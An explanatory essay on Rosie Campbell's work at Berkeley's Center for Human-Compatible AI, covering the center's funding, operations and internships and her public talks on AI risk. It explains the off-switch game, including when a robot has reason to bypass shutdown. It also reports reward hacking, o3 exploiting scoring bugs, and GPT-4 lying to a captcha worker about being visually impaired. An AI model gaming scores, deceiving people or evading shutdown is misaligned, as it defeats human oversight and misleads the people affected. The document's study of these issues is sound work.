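# Rosie Campbell's work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

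## The research center and how Campbell came to it

Rosie Campbell is managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness and welfare. From late 2017 or early 2018 until about 2019, she was assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI works on AI safety, which is research on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm.

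Between those two jobs, she worked at OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, according to *Rosie Campbell*, a profile from the AI safety training program MATS. The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit in which companies, universities and civil-society groups develop shared practices for AI. CHAI was her first job in the field, and the center was little more than a year old when she left the BBC to join it.

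### A new center in a field with little standing

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, launched CHAI in August 2016. Seven other professors joined as co-investigators or collaborators. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, both computer scientists, and Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and cognitive scientist, were at Berkeley. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan.

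Russell worried that machines carry out the objectives people give them too literally. A household robot told to clean the bath might use a white dress as the rag, because nobody had told it that a clean dress matters more than a clean bath. CHAI says its mission is to turn AI research "towards provably beneficial systems", meaning systems that researchers can show, under stated assumptions, to serve human preferences. Its early agenda included inferring what people value from behavior, text and video, handling goals that nobody can define fully, such as "health", and allowing for human inconsistency.

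Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), a notice dated 29 August, announced a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. That is about $1.1 million a year, but Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records Russell's estimate that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had other grants, the largest of them $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had already committed most of that money or soon would. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give substantially in the near future.

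The grantmaker's reasons were mostly about field-building, which means increasing the number of people and institutions working on a problem. A well-funded center at a major university would give curious researchers somewhere to learn about AI safety, and would help establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy was not especially confident. It put the chance at 50% that two years later CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of its technical advisers. The two years ran out in August 2018, during Campbell's time there. (The funder did come back: Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, awarded after she had gone.)

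Alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values, had a poor reputation among academics. Much of the early work had developed outside universities, around Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One MIRI researcher, Andrew Critch, took leave to help launch both CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university research groups. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likens the reaction to the suspicion people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion.

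Both are looking back years later, and Transformer is not the most detached source, since its primary funder is Coefficient Giving. But there is also evidence from the time. Open Philanthropy wrote that it knew of no comparably senior, mainstream academic as focused on these risks as Russell. In November 2016, as CHAI's *News RSS feed* records, Russell and Allan Dafoe published "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence" in MIT Technology Review. The title suggests they were writing for readers who doubted that experts were worried.

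CHAI was founded because AI might not help humanity, but press coverage could obscure that purpose. Khan's (2016) Los Angeles Times article, *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*, reported CHAI's launch alongside a new center at the University of Southern California for applying AI to social problems, and presented both as studying how AI can help humanity.

### Why an unsure machine has reason to defer

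Usually, an AI's designer fixes an objective and the machine pursues it. CHAI's central idea was to leave the machine unsure what the objective is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) worked this out in about the simplest setting possible. CHAI and Open Philanthropy were among the paper's funders, and Russell was one of its four authors. Campbell was not an author, and was still at the BBC when the paper appeared in November 2016.

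A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to fix this by adjusting the machine's objective, but had at best made it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a machine with a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

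Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's goal is to produce value for the human, but it does not know how much value the action has.

Suppose the robot's evidence makes the action equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human. These numbers are illustrative and not from the paper.

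- Acting at once is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a perfectly informed human is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

So the robot does best by waiting, because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is good, just as a test result helps a person choose a treatment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

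If the human makes the wrong call with probability *e*, the good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth ½ × 10(1 − *e*) − ½ × 6*e* = 5 − 8*e*, which exceeds 2 only when *e* is below 0.375. If the human decides by flipping a coin, waiting is worth 1, and the robot should ignore the switch.

The tolerance for error also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. With the same two payoffs:

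| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 37.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 7.5 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 8.4 | 9 | 6.25% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | none |

The last row matters most for safety. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a human, even a perfect one, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch.

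A constant error rate is cruder than the model in the paper, where the human errs mostly when little is at stake. There the probability that the human allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), with a larger β meaning a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

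Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission tracks the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty gives the robot more reason to wait, but only to the extent that the human's choices are informative. The robot has less reason to wait when the product of its confidence and the chance of an override is larger.

Sometimes the formula tells the robot not to defer, and the authors think that is right. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

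A designer also cannot simply make the robot as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a real system. The game consists of a single decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that with another source available, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. They also left the case where the robot's model of the human is wrong for later work. If I were a designer, I would worry most about that case, because the whole argument depends on that model.

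Other researchers kept working on the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the bell curve and the specific error model, and reduced the robot's choice to five statistics for any pattern of belief and human irrationality. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extended the model to players who do not see the whole situation.

### From the BBC to Berkeley

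Campbell came to the center from broadcasting. She studied physics, with a good deal of philosophy on the side, then became interested in programming and did a master's in computer science. In Knowledge Distillation's *Inside OpenAI's trust and safety operation*, a podcast interview from her years at OpenAI, she says she was following her interests "without a grand plan". She then joined BBC Research & Development, the broadcaster's engineering lab, as a research engineer.

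One of her projects there used AI to cover live events. The BBC was filming at only about six of the nearly 100 music venues at the Glastonbury festival, because a conventional broadcast needs several camera operators, a director and a vision mixer. *AI in Production*, a paper by Wright, Allnutt, Campbell and eight others, describes a prototype called Ed that was designed to work without most of that crew.

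Ed took video from fixed ultra-high-definition cameras and cropped each wide picture into several closer shots. Software detected faces, the direction each person was looking and who was speaking. Ed then framed, timed and chose shots by rules the team had drawn from interviews with production staff: keep the speaker in shot, leave space in the direction a person is facing, and cut away now and then to a reaction. If shots had to last two to four seconds, for instance, Ed planned a cut every three seconds, then moved each one by up to half a second toward the moment someone started or stopped talking.

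The team then had four professionals frame the same footage and asked 24 viewers to compare the results. Viewers disliked some of Ed's shots for reasons the rules didn't cover, such as a sign or the top of a head being cut off by the edge of the picture. Wright and colleagues concluded that relying on a finite list of rules was a limitation because production is at least as much art as science, and they looked to machine learning for improvements. The paper won a best-paper award at IBC, a broadcasting industry conference, according to TVBEurope's *BBC R&D wins IBC Best Conference Paper Award*.

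In the Future of Life Institute's *Rosie Campbell*, a question-and-answer profile from her time at CHAI, Campbell says that learning about machine learning on the live-events project made her aware of its "incredible potential opportunities and risks". The project may also look like a small version of CHAI's problem, since the engineers could not write down everything people wanted from a camera shot, but her account of the connection is more general.

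Campbell says in *Speaker Bio* that she co-founded Manchester Futurists, a community group that discusses the social implications of new technology, and a machine-learning interest group within the BBC. Around the same time she read *Doing Good Better*, a book about effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The book dealt with causes like global poverty and animal welfare. Reading further, she found that effective altruists also worried about AI, and that very few people were working on its risks.

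Campbell had a coaching session with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization with roots in effective altruism, and the adviser pointed her to the role at CHAI. Her mix of physics, philosophy and computer science had made her think she might suit the field, though the role was not a research job.

Campbell called the move a risk because it took her from the technical side to operations and management. She told the Future of Life Institute that the role was "quite different" from her previous work and that "luckily it worked out". Operations here means supporting researchers through work such as hiring, budgets and events. Her degrees and her BBC record were evidence that she could build things, but much weaker evidence that she could help run a university center. She may also have been giving up a doctorate. *Keynote Talks* (2017), the program of a workshop held that October, describes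 her as working toward one on convolutional neural networks, a type of model used to analyze images, while her later biographies list only her bachelor's and master's degrees. The change of country and the field's poor standing presumably added to the risk, but she does not give them as reasons.

### The start date

Sources give different dates for when Campbell started the job. According to BBC R&D's staff page, quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* from a copy archived in May 2018, she left in October 2017 to become CHAI's assistant director. The timeline therefore gives October 2017 as the month she joined. In the Knowledge Distillation interview, however, Campbell says she moved to the United States in 2018 to take the role.

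The two statements are compatible if some months passed between her leaving the BBC and arriving in Berkeley. In the Roots of Progress Institute's *Rosie Campbell*, a first-person profile, she says she left research engineering in 2017, which supports the first part of that sequence. The BBC page is better evidence for her departure because it was written within months of the event, while her own memory is better evidence for the move. Neither source shows whether she worked for CHAI from Britain in between, so her start date can only be narrowed to late 2017 or early 2018.

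## Running the center and bringing in researchers

In the Knowledge Distillation interview, Campbell said she spent "a couple of years" trying to grow the research team and learning about AI safety. She told the Future of Life Institute that she enjoyed the people and the conversation, but sometimes envied friends at lean startups who didn't have to "handle so much bureaucracy."

The center's growth brought more administrative work. Bringing even a summer intern into a university can take approvals, payroll forms and a visa.

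### The assistant director's duties

The most detailed description of the post comes from UC Berkeley's *Administrative Officer (4800 CX) Job #79360*, a notice from 2025, about six years after Campbell left. The university divided the assistant director's time like this:

| Share of time | Work |
|---|---|
| 50% | Administration, events and communications, including budgets, grants, workshops, and approvals for new hires, interns and visitors |
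| 20% | Looking for chances to collaborate, reach the public and expand, and recommending them to the faculty |
| 10% | Website, newsletters and correspondence |
| 5% | Managing staff and contractors who help junior researchers |
| 5% | Financial and personnel reports |
| 5% | Committees |
| 5% | Help with fundraising |

Martin Fukui held Campbell's former post by December 2019. *AMA*, a question-and-answer session by Bernath, Fukui, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), describes him as overseeing operations, hiring, finances, external communication and events. Campbell probably had most of the same duties, since the job is unlikely to have changed completely in the short time between them.

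Fukui probably had more help than Campbell, though. Pereira advertised for an operations assistant to work with Fukui, and Caroline Jeanmaire ran partnerships and external relations from 2019 to 2021 (CHAI, *Our People*). CHAI had five staff in September 2020 (Russell, 2020, *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*).

Campbell's communications work included posting an "Interview about CHAI" to the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 December 2018, under the username rosiecampbell, and giving public talks as assistant director. Her forum profile says she continued to advise CHAI on "strategy and operations" after leaving, which suggests that colleagues wanted her opinion on more than administration.

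The faculty led the research and supervised the students. The executive director, Mark Nitzberg, has a doctorate in computer vision and founded a company that made assistive technology for people with low vision. Amazon bought the company, and he worked there before CHAI. He also heads strategic outreach for Berkeley AI Research, a larger group at the university. CHAI describes his career but not his duties, so how he and the assistant director divided the work is partly a guess. His titles suggest that he represented the center to outsiders, while the assistant director kept it running. Both jobs involved some outreach.

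CHAI began with eight professors, and Russell reports that by September 2020 it had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate students and postdocs. Critch became its first research scientist in March 2018, according to Timelines. The research engineers Cody Wild and Steven Wang started the same year, as did the PhD students Dan Hendrycks and Sam Toyer.

None of these sources credits Campbell with recruiting any of them. If her job was like the 2025 version, she handled approvals and helped new students settle in, while the faculty decided whom to take.

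### How BERI got around the university's limits

Before CHAI had an assistant director, researchers did some of this work themselves. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a PhD at Berkeley, built and maintained CHAI's website. During its first annual workshop in May 2017, the center was making arrangements at short notice and outside office hours, with no university staff free to help.

BERI stepped in both times. It hired an event coordinator for the workshop and lent CHAI a web developer while the center tried to hire its own through the university. In a 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI asked for money to do this regularly. The arrangement had four steps:

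1. A funder gave money to BERI, not to the university.
2. CHAI told BERI what it needed. BERI's executive director judged how much the task mattered and whether someone else could do it.
3. BERI hired a contractor or part-time employee, typically after trying the person out on smaller projects for two months.
4. That person worked for CHAI's researchers, and BERI dealt with the contract and the pay.

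A small nonprofit could do this quickly because it had little bureaucracy and few restrictions on what it could buy. BERI wanted to hire a machine-learning engineer, a Python developer, an event coordinator, an illustrator, someone to format papers, and a generalist for odd jobs such as finding ergonomic desks.

The engineer would reproduce published results and turn theoretical algorithms into working code. BERI argued that this work does little for young academics, who need to publish papers, but is useful experience for someone who wants a job in industry. So hiring more PhD students would not necessarily get the work done.

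In July 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890 to BERI, the full amount of its main request. Over a year and a half, BERI had budgeted $241,400 for contractors working with CHAI and $162,490, about 40% of the grant, for its own core operations as an intermediary. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant because it thought universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support.

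In January 2019, while Campbell was probably still at CHAI, Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 for BERI to hire machine-learning research engineers for the center. This time, its reason was that CHAI "could make more progress with more engineering support," a view it based on conversations with professors and students. They knew what was slowing them down, but they also stood to benefit from the extra engineers.

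In November 2019, BERI received a larger grant, which Good Ventures lists as $705,000 over two years for further work with CHAI. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) lists a separate $200,000 awarded that month directly to the university for research by graduate students and postdocs. So Open Philanthropy was still willing to fund the university, and it used BERI for the kinds of spending that universities handled badly.

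It is difficult to tell how well the arrangement worked. The testimonials come from BERI's own funding application. Milli gave the most specific one, saying that the contractor usually finished website requests the same day, faster than she had done them herself, and that she could give more attention to research. BERI planned to judge itself mainly by whether researchers felt satisfied and supported. It also planned to estimate the hours it saved them, but to share those estimates only with funders.

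BERI began supporting CHAI before Campbell arrived, and the grant notices do not mention her. She may well have dealt with the contractors, since somebody at CHAI had to say what the center needed, and managing contractors is part of the 2025 version of her job. Fukui later used the same expense software as BERI, so by his time the assistant director's work and BERI's were clearly connected. The arrangement lasted, and CHAI lists J.P. Gonzales, Russell's executive assistant, as a BERI employee who works inside the center.

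### The internship

CHAI also had an internship before Campbell joined. MIRI (2017) announced it on 11 February as a joint summer program. CHCAI (an earlier abbreviation for CHAI) and MIRI called it "new and somewhat experimental" in *CHCAI MIRI research internship in AI safety*.

Applicants sent a CV, a piece of technical writing of which they were the main author, and a research proposal of one or two pages. The proposal had to name a problem they could make progress on over the summer, suggest some approaches, and fit a particular research agenda or adviser. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for example, wanted people with a background in theoretical economics to apply game theory to AI safety. The proposals were meant to show that applicants could come up with a sensible project, and interns did not have to carry them out.

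The advisers would guide the research but not teach the background. Most interns would come for twelve weeks from early June. The program paid basic living expenses, offered help finding housing, and helped foreign interns with their visa documents. These tasks are the ones an assistant director is most likely to have handled in later years.

Other people also recruited for the program. Daniel Filan (2018), a PhD student at the center, advertised that year's places on the forum LessWrong on 16 January in *Research internship position at CHAI*. He also talked to people about careers at CHAI at an effective altruism conference that June. By the end of 2019, the assistant director, Martin Fukui, was doing some of the recruiting. In *CHAI Internship applications are due by 12/15* (2019), he asked readers to spread the word and send him their questions.

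CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) describes what the interns did. Each spent a semester on their own research project, and a PhD student mentored them from the start of the project through publication. They also attended seminars and got some idea of what a doctorate would be like. CHAI named nine interns: Jordan Alexander, Beth Barnes, Chris Cundy, James Drain, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Matthew Rahtz, Aaron David Tucker, Alex Turner and Steven Wang.

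Several of them stayed in the field:

- Barnes went to DeepMind, where Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists her as research assistant to the chief scientist. She later founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what advanced AI models can do.
- Turner was one of two winners of an AI Alignment Prize, as CHAI reported in its news. His paper proposed penalizing an AI system for changing its ability to achieve other goals, as a way to limit side effects. He returned to CHAI as a research fellow in 2022 and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind.
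- Wang stayed at CHAI as a research engineer until 2021, then completed a master's degree at ETH Zurich in 2023.
- Cundy began a PhD at Stanford's AI lab.

These are impressive careers for such a small group, but they do not show how much the internship helped, because CHAI chose people who were already likely to do well. The 2017 organizers expected most successful applicants to have a PhD or be working on one, or to be exceptional students with evidence of research ability, such as publications. Wang had already worked with two CHAI researchers as a Berkeley undergraduate.

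A fairer test would compare the interns with applicants whom CHAI narrowly rejected. If those applicants had gone on to similar jobs, the internship would have made little difference to the interns' careers. CHAI has published no such comparison.

Rahtz's comment is more direct evidence of an effect, because he describes a change in himself. He told CHAI that he left with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable." But this is one intern's opinion, and CHAI chose to publish it. Even if the program changed all nine interns, the PhD students who mentored them would presumably deserve most of the credit. Campbell's share would depend on how much of the organizing she did.

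### Two workshops in 2018

The center also brought researchers together for shorter periods. Timelines gives 28–29 April 2018 as the planned dates of CHAI's second annual workshop, while CHAI (2018) gives 27–30 April in an account of Filan's activities. At the workshop, Filan met people who worked on alignment or were interested in it, and they discussed current research and where the field should go next.

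As in 2017, much of the event fell outside normal office hours, but CHAI now had an assistant director. The 2025 notice lists workshops among the duties, so Campbell probably helped organize this one.

A smaller workshop for interns took place over a weekend in August. CHAI (2018) lists thirteen participants: five from CHAI, seven from MIRI and one with no affiliation. They discussed the conceptual foundations of AI safety and its open problems. The workshop gave the CHAI interns a chance to meet people with a different approach, since MIRI's interests included how a program can reason about itself.

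The center's list of nine interns includes four of the five CHAI participants. It doesn't include the fifth, Lawrence Chan, so it may be incomplete. Chan later did a PhD at Berkeley and joined METR.

### Does operations work multiply research?

People who recommend operations jobs often say that good operations staff multiply what researchers can do, an idea that was popular in effective altruism when Campbell was at CHAI. In the July 2018 podcast episode *#36*, Wiblin and Harris called operations management a "bottleneck" for the movement.

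The idea is plausible. Suppose an assistant director works 40 hours a week at a center with 30 researchers, roughly CHAI's size in 2020. If each researcher saves more than 80 minutes a week, the center gains more hours of research than the assistant director works. If each saves two hours, the center gains 60 hours of research time for 40 hours of operations work.

But this is the value of filling the job, which can be much larger than the value of hiring one particular person. If the next-best candidate would have saved each researcher an hour and 45 minutes, the center would still have gained 52.5 hours, and choosing the better candidate would add only 7.5. (These savings are invented. Nobody has published real figures for CHAI.) So the number of good applicants matters a great deal.

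By 2021, there seemed to be plenty of candidates for operations jobs. In the session by Bernath and colleagues, Fukui said that operations staff he met in 2019 thought the need for more staff had fallen after a wave of applicants filled many of the jobs. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had no trouble finding well-qualified candidates. Other participants disagreed somewhat, and one thought staff were still hard to find, though easier than before.

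The shortage is now being discussed again, but mostly for senior people. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, cites two surveys in which AI safety groups said they struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts. Few candidates have both management experience and a good understanding of AI safety. In April 2026, BERI advertised for such a person, a deputy director who would do what would be "five or six roles at a larger organization" and eventually take over. It offered $3,000 to anyone who referred the successful candidate.

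Renee T, who had just started looking for operations jobs in AI safety and governance, found it hard to reconcile the calls for more generalists with candidates' experiences. Both sides may be right, since an organization can have far more applicants than it needs for a junior post and still find nobody it would trust to lead it.

Campbell's case falls somewhere in between, because her post covered the general running of a center, but the center was small and she came to it from engineering. She would not have looked like the experienced manager 80,000 Hours now describes, although it also says that many organizations train junior staff for senior jobs because outside candidates are so scarce. If operations staff were scarce in 2017, hiring her may have made a large difference. One participant in the 2021 session doubted that they were scarce, and was surprised that organizations had found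 these jobs hard to fill.

The surveys also don't show whether operations staff multiply research output. They show which posts employers find hard to fill, and such posts can have little effect on a group's output. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that operations staff have trouble pointing to tangible results and that outsiders may never see what they contributed. The clearest example of operations work helping research at CHAI is still Milli's website, where a contractor took over a routine job and freed some of a researcher's time.

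## What Campbell said publicly about AI risk and careers

Campbell's public work at CHAI is better documented than her administrative work. In late 2018 and early 2019 she gave talks and an interview, and appeared in a long Vox article about AI risk. She wasn't one of the center's researchers, so she often explained other people's ideas, and it isn't always easy to tell which views were her own.

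### Explaining AI to outsiders

Much of this came through Mia Dand, who heads the research and advisory firm Lighthouse3. Dand's *100 Women in AI Ethics*, dated 30 October 2018, lists women to follow on the subject. Campbell is number 83 in Lighthouse3's copy, which is ordered alphabetically by first name.

Nominees had to identify as women, focus primarily on the ethics of AI, and actively promote responsible AI. People could nominate themselves or others. Dand made the list to rebut technology leaders who complained that they couldn't find accomplished women, according to Northeastern University's *She was named one of the 100 most brilliant women in AI*. Being on the list is better evidence of visibility than of expertise. Still, few people would describe a university administrator as focusing primarily on AI ethics unless she also had a public role.

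The day after the list came out, CHAI (2018) reported that Dand had also invited Campbell to a fireside chat. Dand also helped organize the San Francisco AI meetup, where Campbell gave a talk called "AI/Machine Learning 101: Demystifying DNNs" (deep neural networks). So the list, the chat and the talk are not independent signs of recognition.

The talk was an introduction for beginners. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences*, Campbell explained what a neuron is, how neurons form a network, why convolutional networks had attracted so much attention, and what challenges and opportunities AI progress brings.

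An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. In a network, one layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. Training adjusts the weights to bring the final output closer to a target the engineers chose. A convolutional network, the type Campbell had studied before CHAI, applies the same small set of weights across an image, so it can detect an edge or a face anywhere in it.

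The safety argument is hard to follow without this background, though none of it is specific to AI safety. Engineers choose the target, and training finds the weights. Nobody writes down the rules the network uses to reach the target, so nobody can simply read them to check whether they are right.

The chat with Dand, titled "Keeping AI Safe and Beneficial for Humanity", was more directly about the center. CHAI lists the topics as the center's mission and approach, the alignment problem, and "why you might or might not believe AI safety research is important." The last topic suggests that Campbell did not expect her audience to accept the center's premise.

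The chat is probably the "Interview about CHAI" that Campbell posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, because the post linked to Medium, where Dand also published, and its title fits the topics of the chat. The post received 16 points and no comments.

### A big worry "writ small"

Campbell reached a larger audience later that month through Kelsey Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, which Vox published on 21 December 2018. Piper describes two harms that AI was already causing. Programs that predict which convicted felons will reoffend learn from a justice system biased against black and low-income people, and websites can raise their revenue by becoming more addictive, which harms their users. Campbell argues that these are examples, "writ small", of what worries experts about general AI, meaning systems that could surpass people in many domains.

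CHAI (2018) announced that the article quoted both Campbell and Russell, but Piper only paraphrases Campbell, in one sentence. Piper then explains, without naming Campbell, that the trouble comes from a gap between what people tell a system to do and what they want. This explanation is in Piper's words, though it may well have come from Campbell.

The reoffending example works like this, with invented numbers:

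1. A court wants to know who will commit another crime. It has no complete record of crimes, so the engineers train the program on arrests.
2. In each of two groups of 100 people, 30 reoffend. The police watch one group more closely and arrest 24 of its 30 reoffenders, but only 12 of the other group's.
3. The program learns to predict a 24% risk for the first group and a 12% risk for the second.
4. The court treats people in the first group as twice as dangerous, although the two groups behave identically.

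The program has done well at its task of predicting arrests. Making it more accurate wouldn't help, because it would just reproduce the policing pattern more closely.

With the website, the problem gets worse as the system gets better at its task. Suppose a user who spends *h* hours a day on a site gets a benefit of 4*h* − *h*², and the software's only target is hours:

| Hours a day (the software's score) | Benefit to the user |
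|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −5 |

At first, the score and the benefit rise together, and anyone checking on the software would be pleased with it. After two hours, the score no longer tracks the benefit. Hadfield-Menell, the former CHAI student behind the off-switch game, later studied this pattern formally. Imbue's *Podcast episode 10* (2021) summarizes his model as showing that pursuing a stand-in for the user's goals is useful at first, then harmful as the system over-optimizes. His remedy is to let the user keep revising the stand-in. Here, the user would ask for a different target once the third hour was no longer worth it.

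The two examples are less alike than "writ small" suggests. The reoffending program uses a bad measure of what the court wants to know. The website's owner may be getting exactly the revenue they want, while someone else suffers. That is partly a conflict of interest between a company and its customers, which a perfectly obedient machine wouldn't fix.

Piper gives a third, clearer example without attributing it to Campbell. People tell a system to get a high score in a video game, hoping that it will learn to play well. If it finds a way to alter the score directly, it does that instead. Piper also cites similar cases from a list collected by Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher. In one, engineers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump and measured how high their feet rose. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. In another, a system found a bug that gave it almost a million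 points, and the researchers never worked out why.

### Does the small case support the large one?

A creature that grows into a pole is funny, and its designers can change the measure and try again. The argument that such failures could threaten humanity also assumes that a system could act effectively across much of the world and that people would be unable to correct it. Biased predictions and addictive websites support neither assumption, which seems to me the most serious objection to Campbell's argument. The software in those cases does not resist correction, though people have found it hard to make companies and courts change it.

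Russell put more weight on the difference. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem*, he traces the risk to the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimizer more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. Midas, similarly, couldn't take back what he had asked for. Campbell's examples show how a machine can end up with the wrong objective, while CHAI's work on the off switch dealt with the other half of the problem, whether people could still stop it. The proofs in that work don't depend on her comparison, so someone could accept them and still think that biased software is a different sort of problem.

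Piper fills the gap with computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources. A chess program, for instance, would find better moves if it could use more computers. Like Russell's coffee-fetching machine, such a system also has a reason to avoid shutdown. Both are reasons to expect resistance from a system that can plan that far ahead, but they don't show that anyone will build one.

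In 2018 many skeptics thought such systems were too far off to worry about. Piper herself wrote that nobody knew how to design an AI that could read a book and retain an understanding of its concepts. AI models can now do this, and they also write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the skeptics' objection is much weaker.

The video-game example has also held up well. In June 2025, METR, the nonprofit founded by former CHAI intern Beth Barnes, reported that recent models were getting impossibly high scores on some of its programming tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 model whether its cheating was what the user had intended, the model's answer was no, so understanding an intention is not enough to make a model follow it. Because METR caught the cheating, these results support the first half of the argument much better than the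 half about losing control.

Campbell gave a newer example in the Knowledge Distillation interview, when she worked at OpenAI. She described a test in which GPT-4 needed a person to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It hired a worker online, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a visual impairment. Campbell took this as an example of how a model could deceive someone to achieve a goal, which is closer to the large worry than anything in the Vox article.

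Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* accepts that highly intelligent AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first. If Campbell is right, the choice is less stark, because learning to specify goals properly would help with both. But some work would help with only one of these problems, such as better crime data, which would help defendants, or the off-switch game, which is about keeping advanced systems under control.

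Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, returned to the comparison in his 2025 essay *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, which places the "capital-D-Doom risks" on the same spectrum as other harms from AI. He asks people who fear doom to talk about risks the public is willing to hear about, and asks everyone else to see doom as their own worries taken one step further. Campbell's comparison similarly linked extreme risks to more familiar worries for Vox's readers, though it had limits as proof. The article still had an audience after she left CHAI, since the EA Handbook, a collection of introductory readings on effective altruism, included it in 2020.

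### Between hopelessness and optimism

Campbell told the Future of Life Institute that when she thought about existential risk, she tended to "veer wildly from feeling pretty hopeless to cautiously optimistic". She was hopeful because the novelty of technical approaches to AI safety kept impressing her, progress seemed to be speeding up, and many thoughtful people were starting to take existential challenges seriously.

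These are reasons to think that the field was growing, but they don't show that it was on course to succeed. Safety research could speed up every year and still fall further behind if AI systems improved faster. The field was also starting from a small base. Piper cites an estimate that around 50 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety in 2018, so five new researchers would have meant 10% growth. Campbell acknowledged that there was "a long way to go".

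She was still ambivalent in her Roots of Progress Institute profile, from her time at OpenAI, where she writes that AI could bring "abundance and flourishing" or catastrophe. In the Knowledge Distillation interview, she was both pessimistic and optimistic about the question of whose values an AI should follow. She suggested the UN's declaration of human rights as a starting point, but doubted that it went far enough. She found it depressing that societies had never settled their disagreements about values, even without AI, but she was very glad to be living now and not a thousand years ago. The question of whose values to follow doesn't arise in the off-switch game, because it has only one human in it.

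### Advice to newcomers

The Future of Life Institute also asked Campbell for advice for women who wanted to enter the field. She said she would love to see more of them, because people trying to solve "big, important problems" might be missing important perspectives. This fits her examples in Vox. Someone from a heavily policed neighborhood is more likely to ask whether arrests are a good measure of crime. A more diverse team can fix such mistakes only if someone with the power to change the target listens.

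She recommended three routes. The first, for people who had technical skills or could acquire them, was to study machine learning and go into research or research engineering. She said they would never lack challenging, well-paid work, which makes this the safest choice for someone who later changes their mind about AI safety.

Campbell suggested social science or philosophy to people without technical skills who enjoyed academic research, because "we often find we need to consult" such experts. But a center can consult a philosopher without hiring one, and CHAI's openings at the time were mostly for people who could do technical research.

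Operations isn't on her list, although she had taken that route herself. This is a little surprising, given that 80,000 Hours had steered her into such a job and was describing operations as a bottleneck in 2018. She may have thought of it as supporting the field rather than contributing to its ideas, or she may have just been answering a short question.

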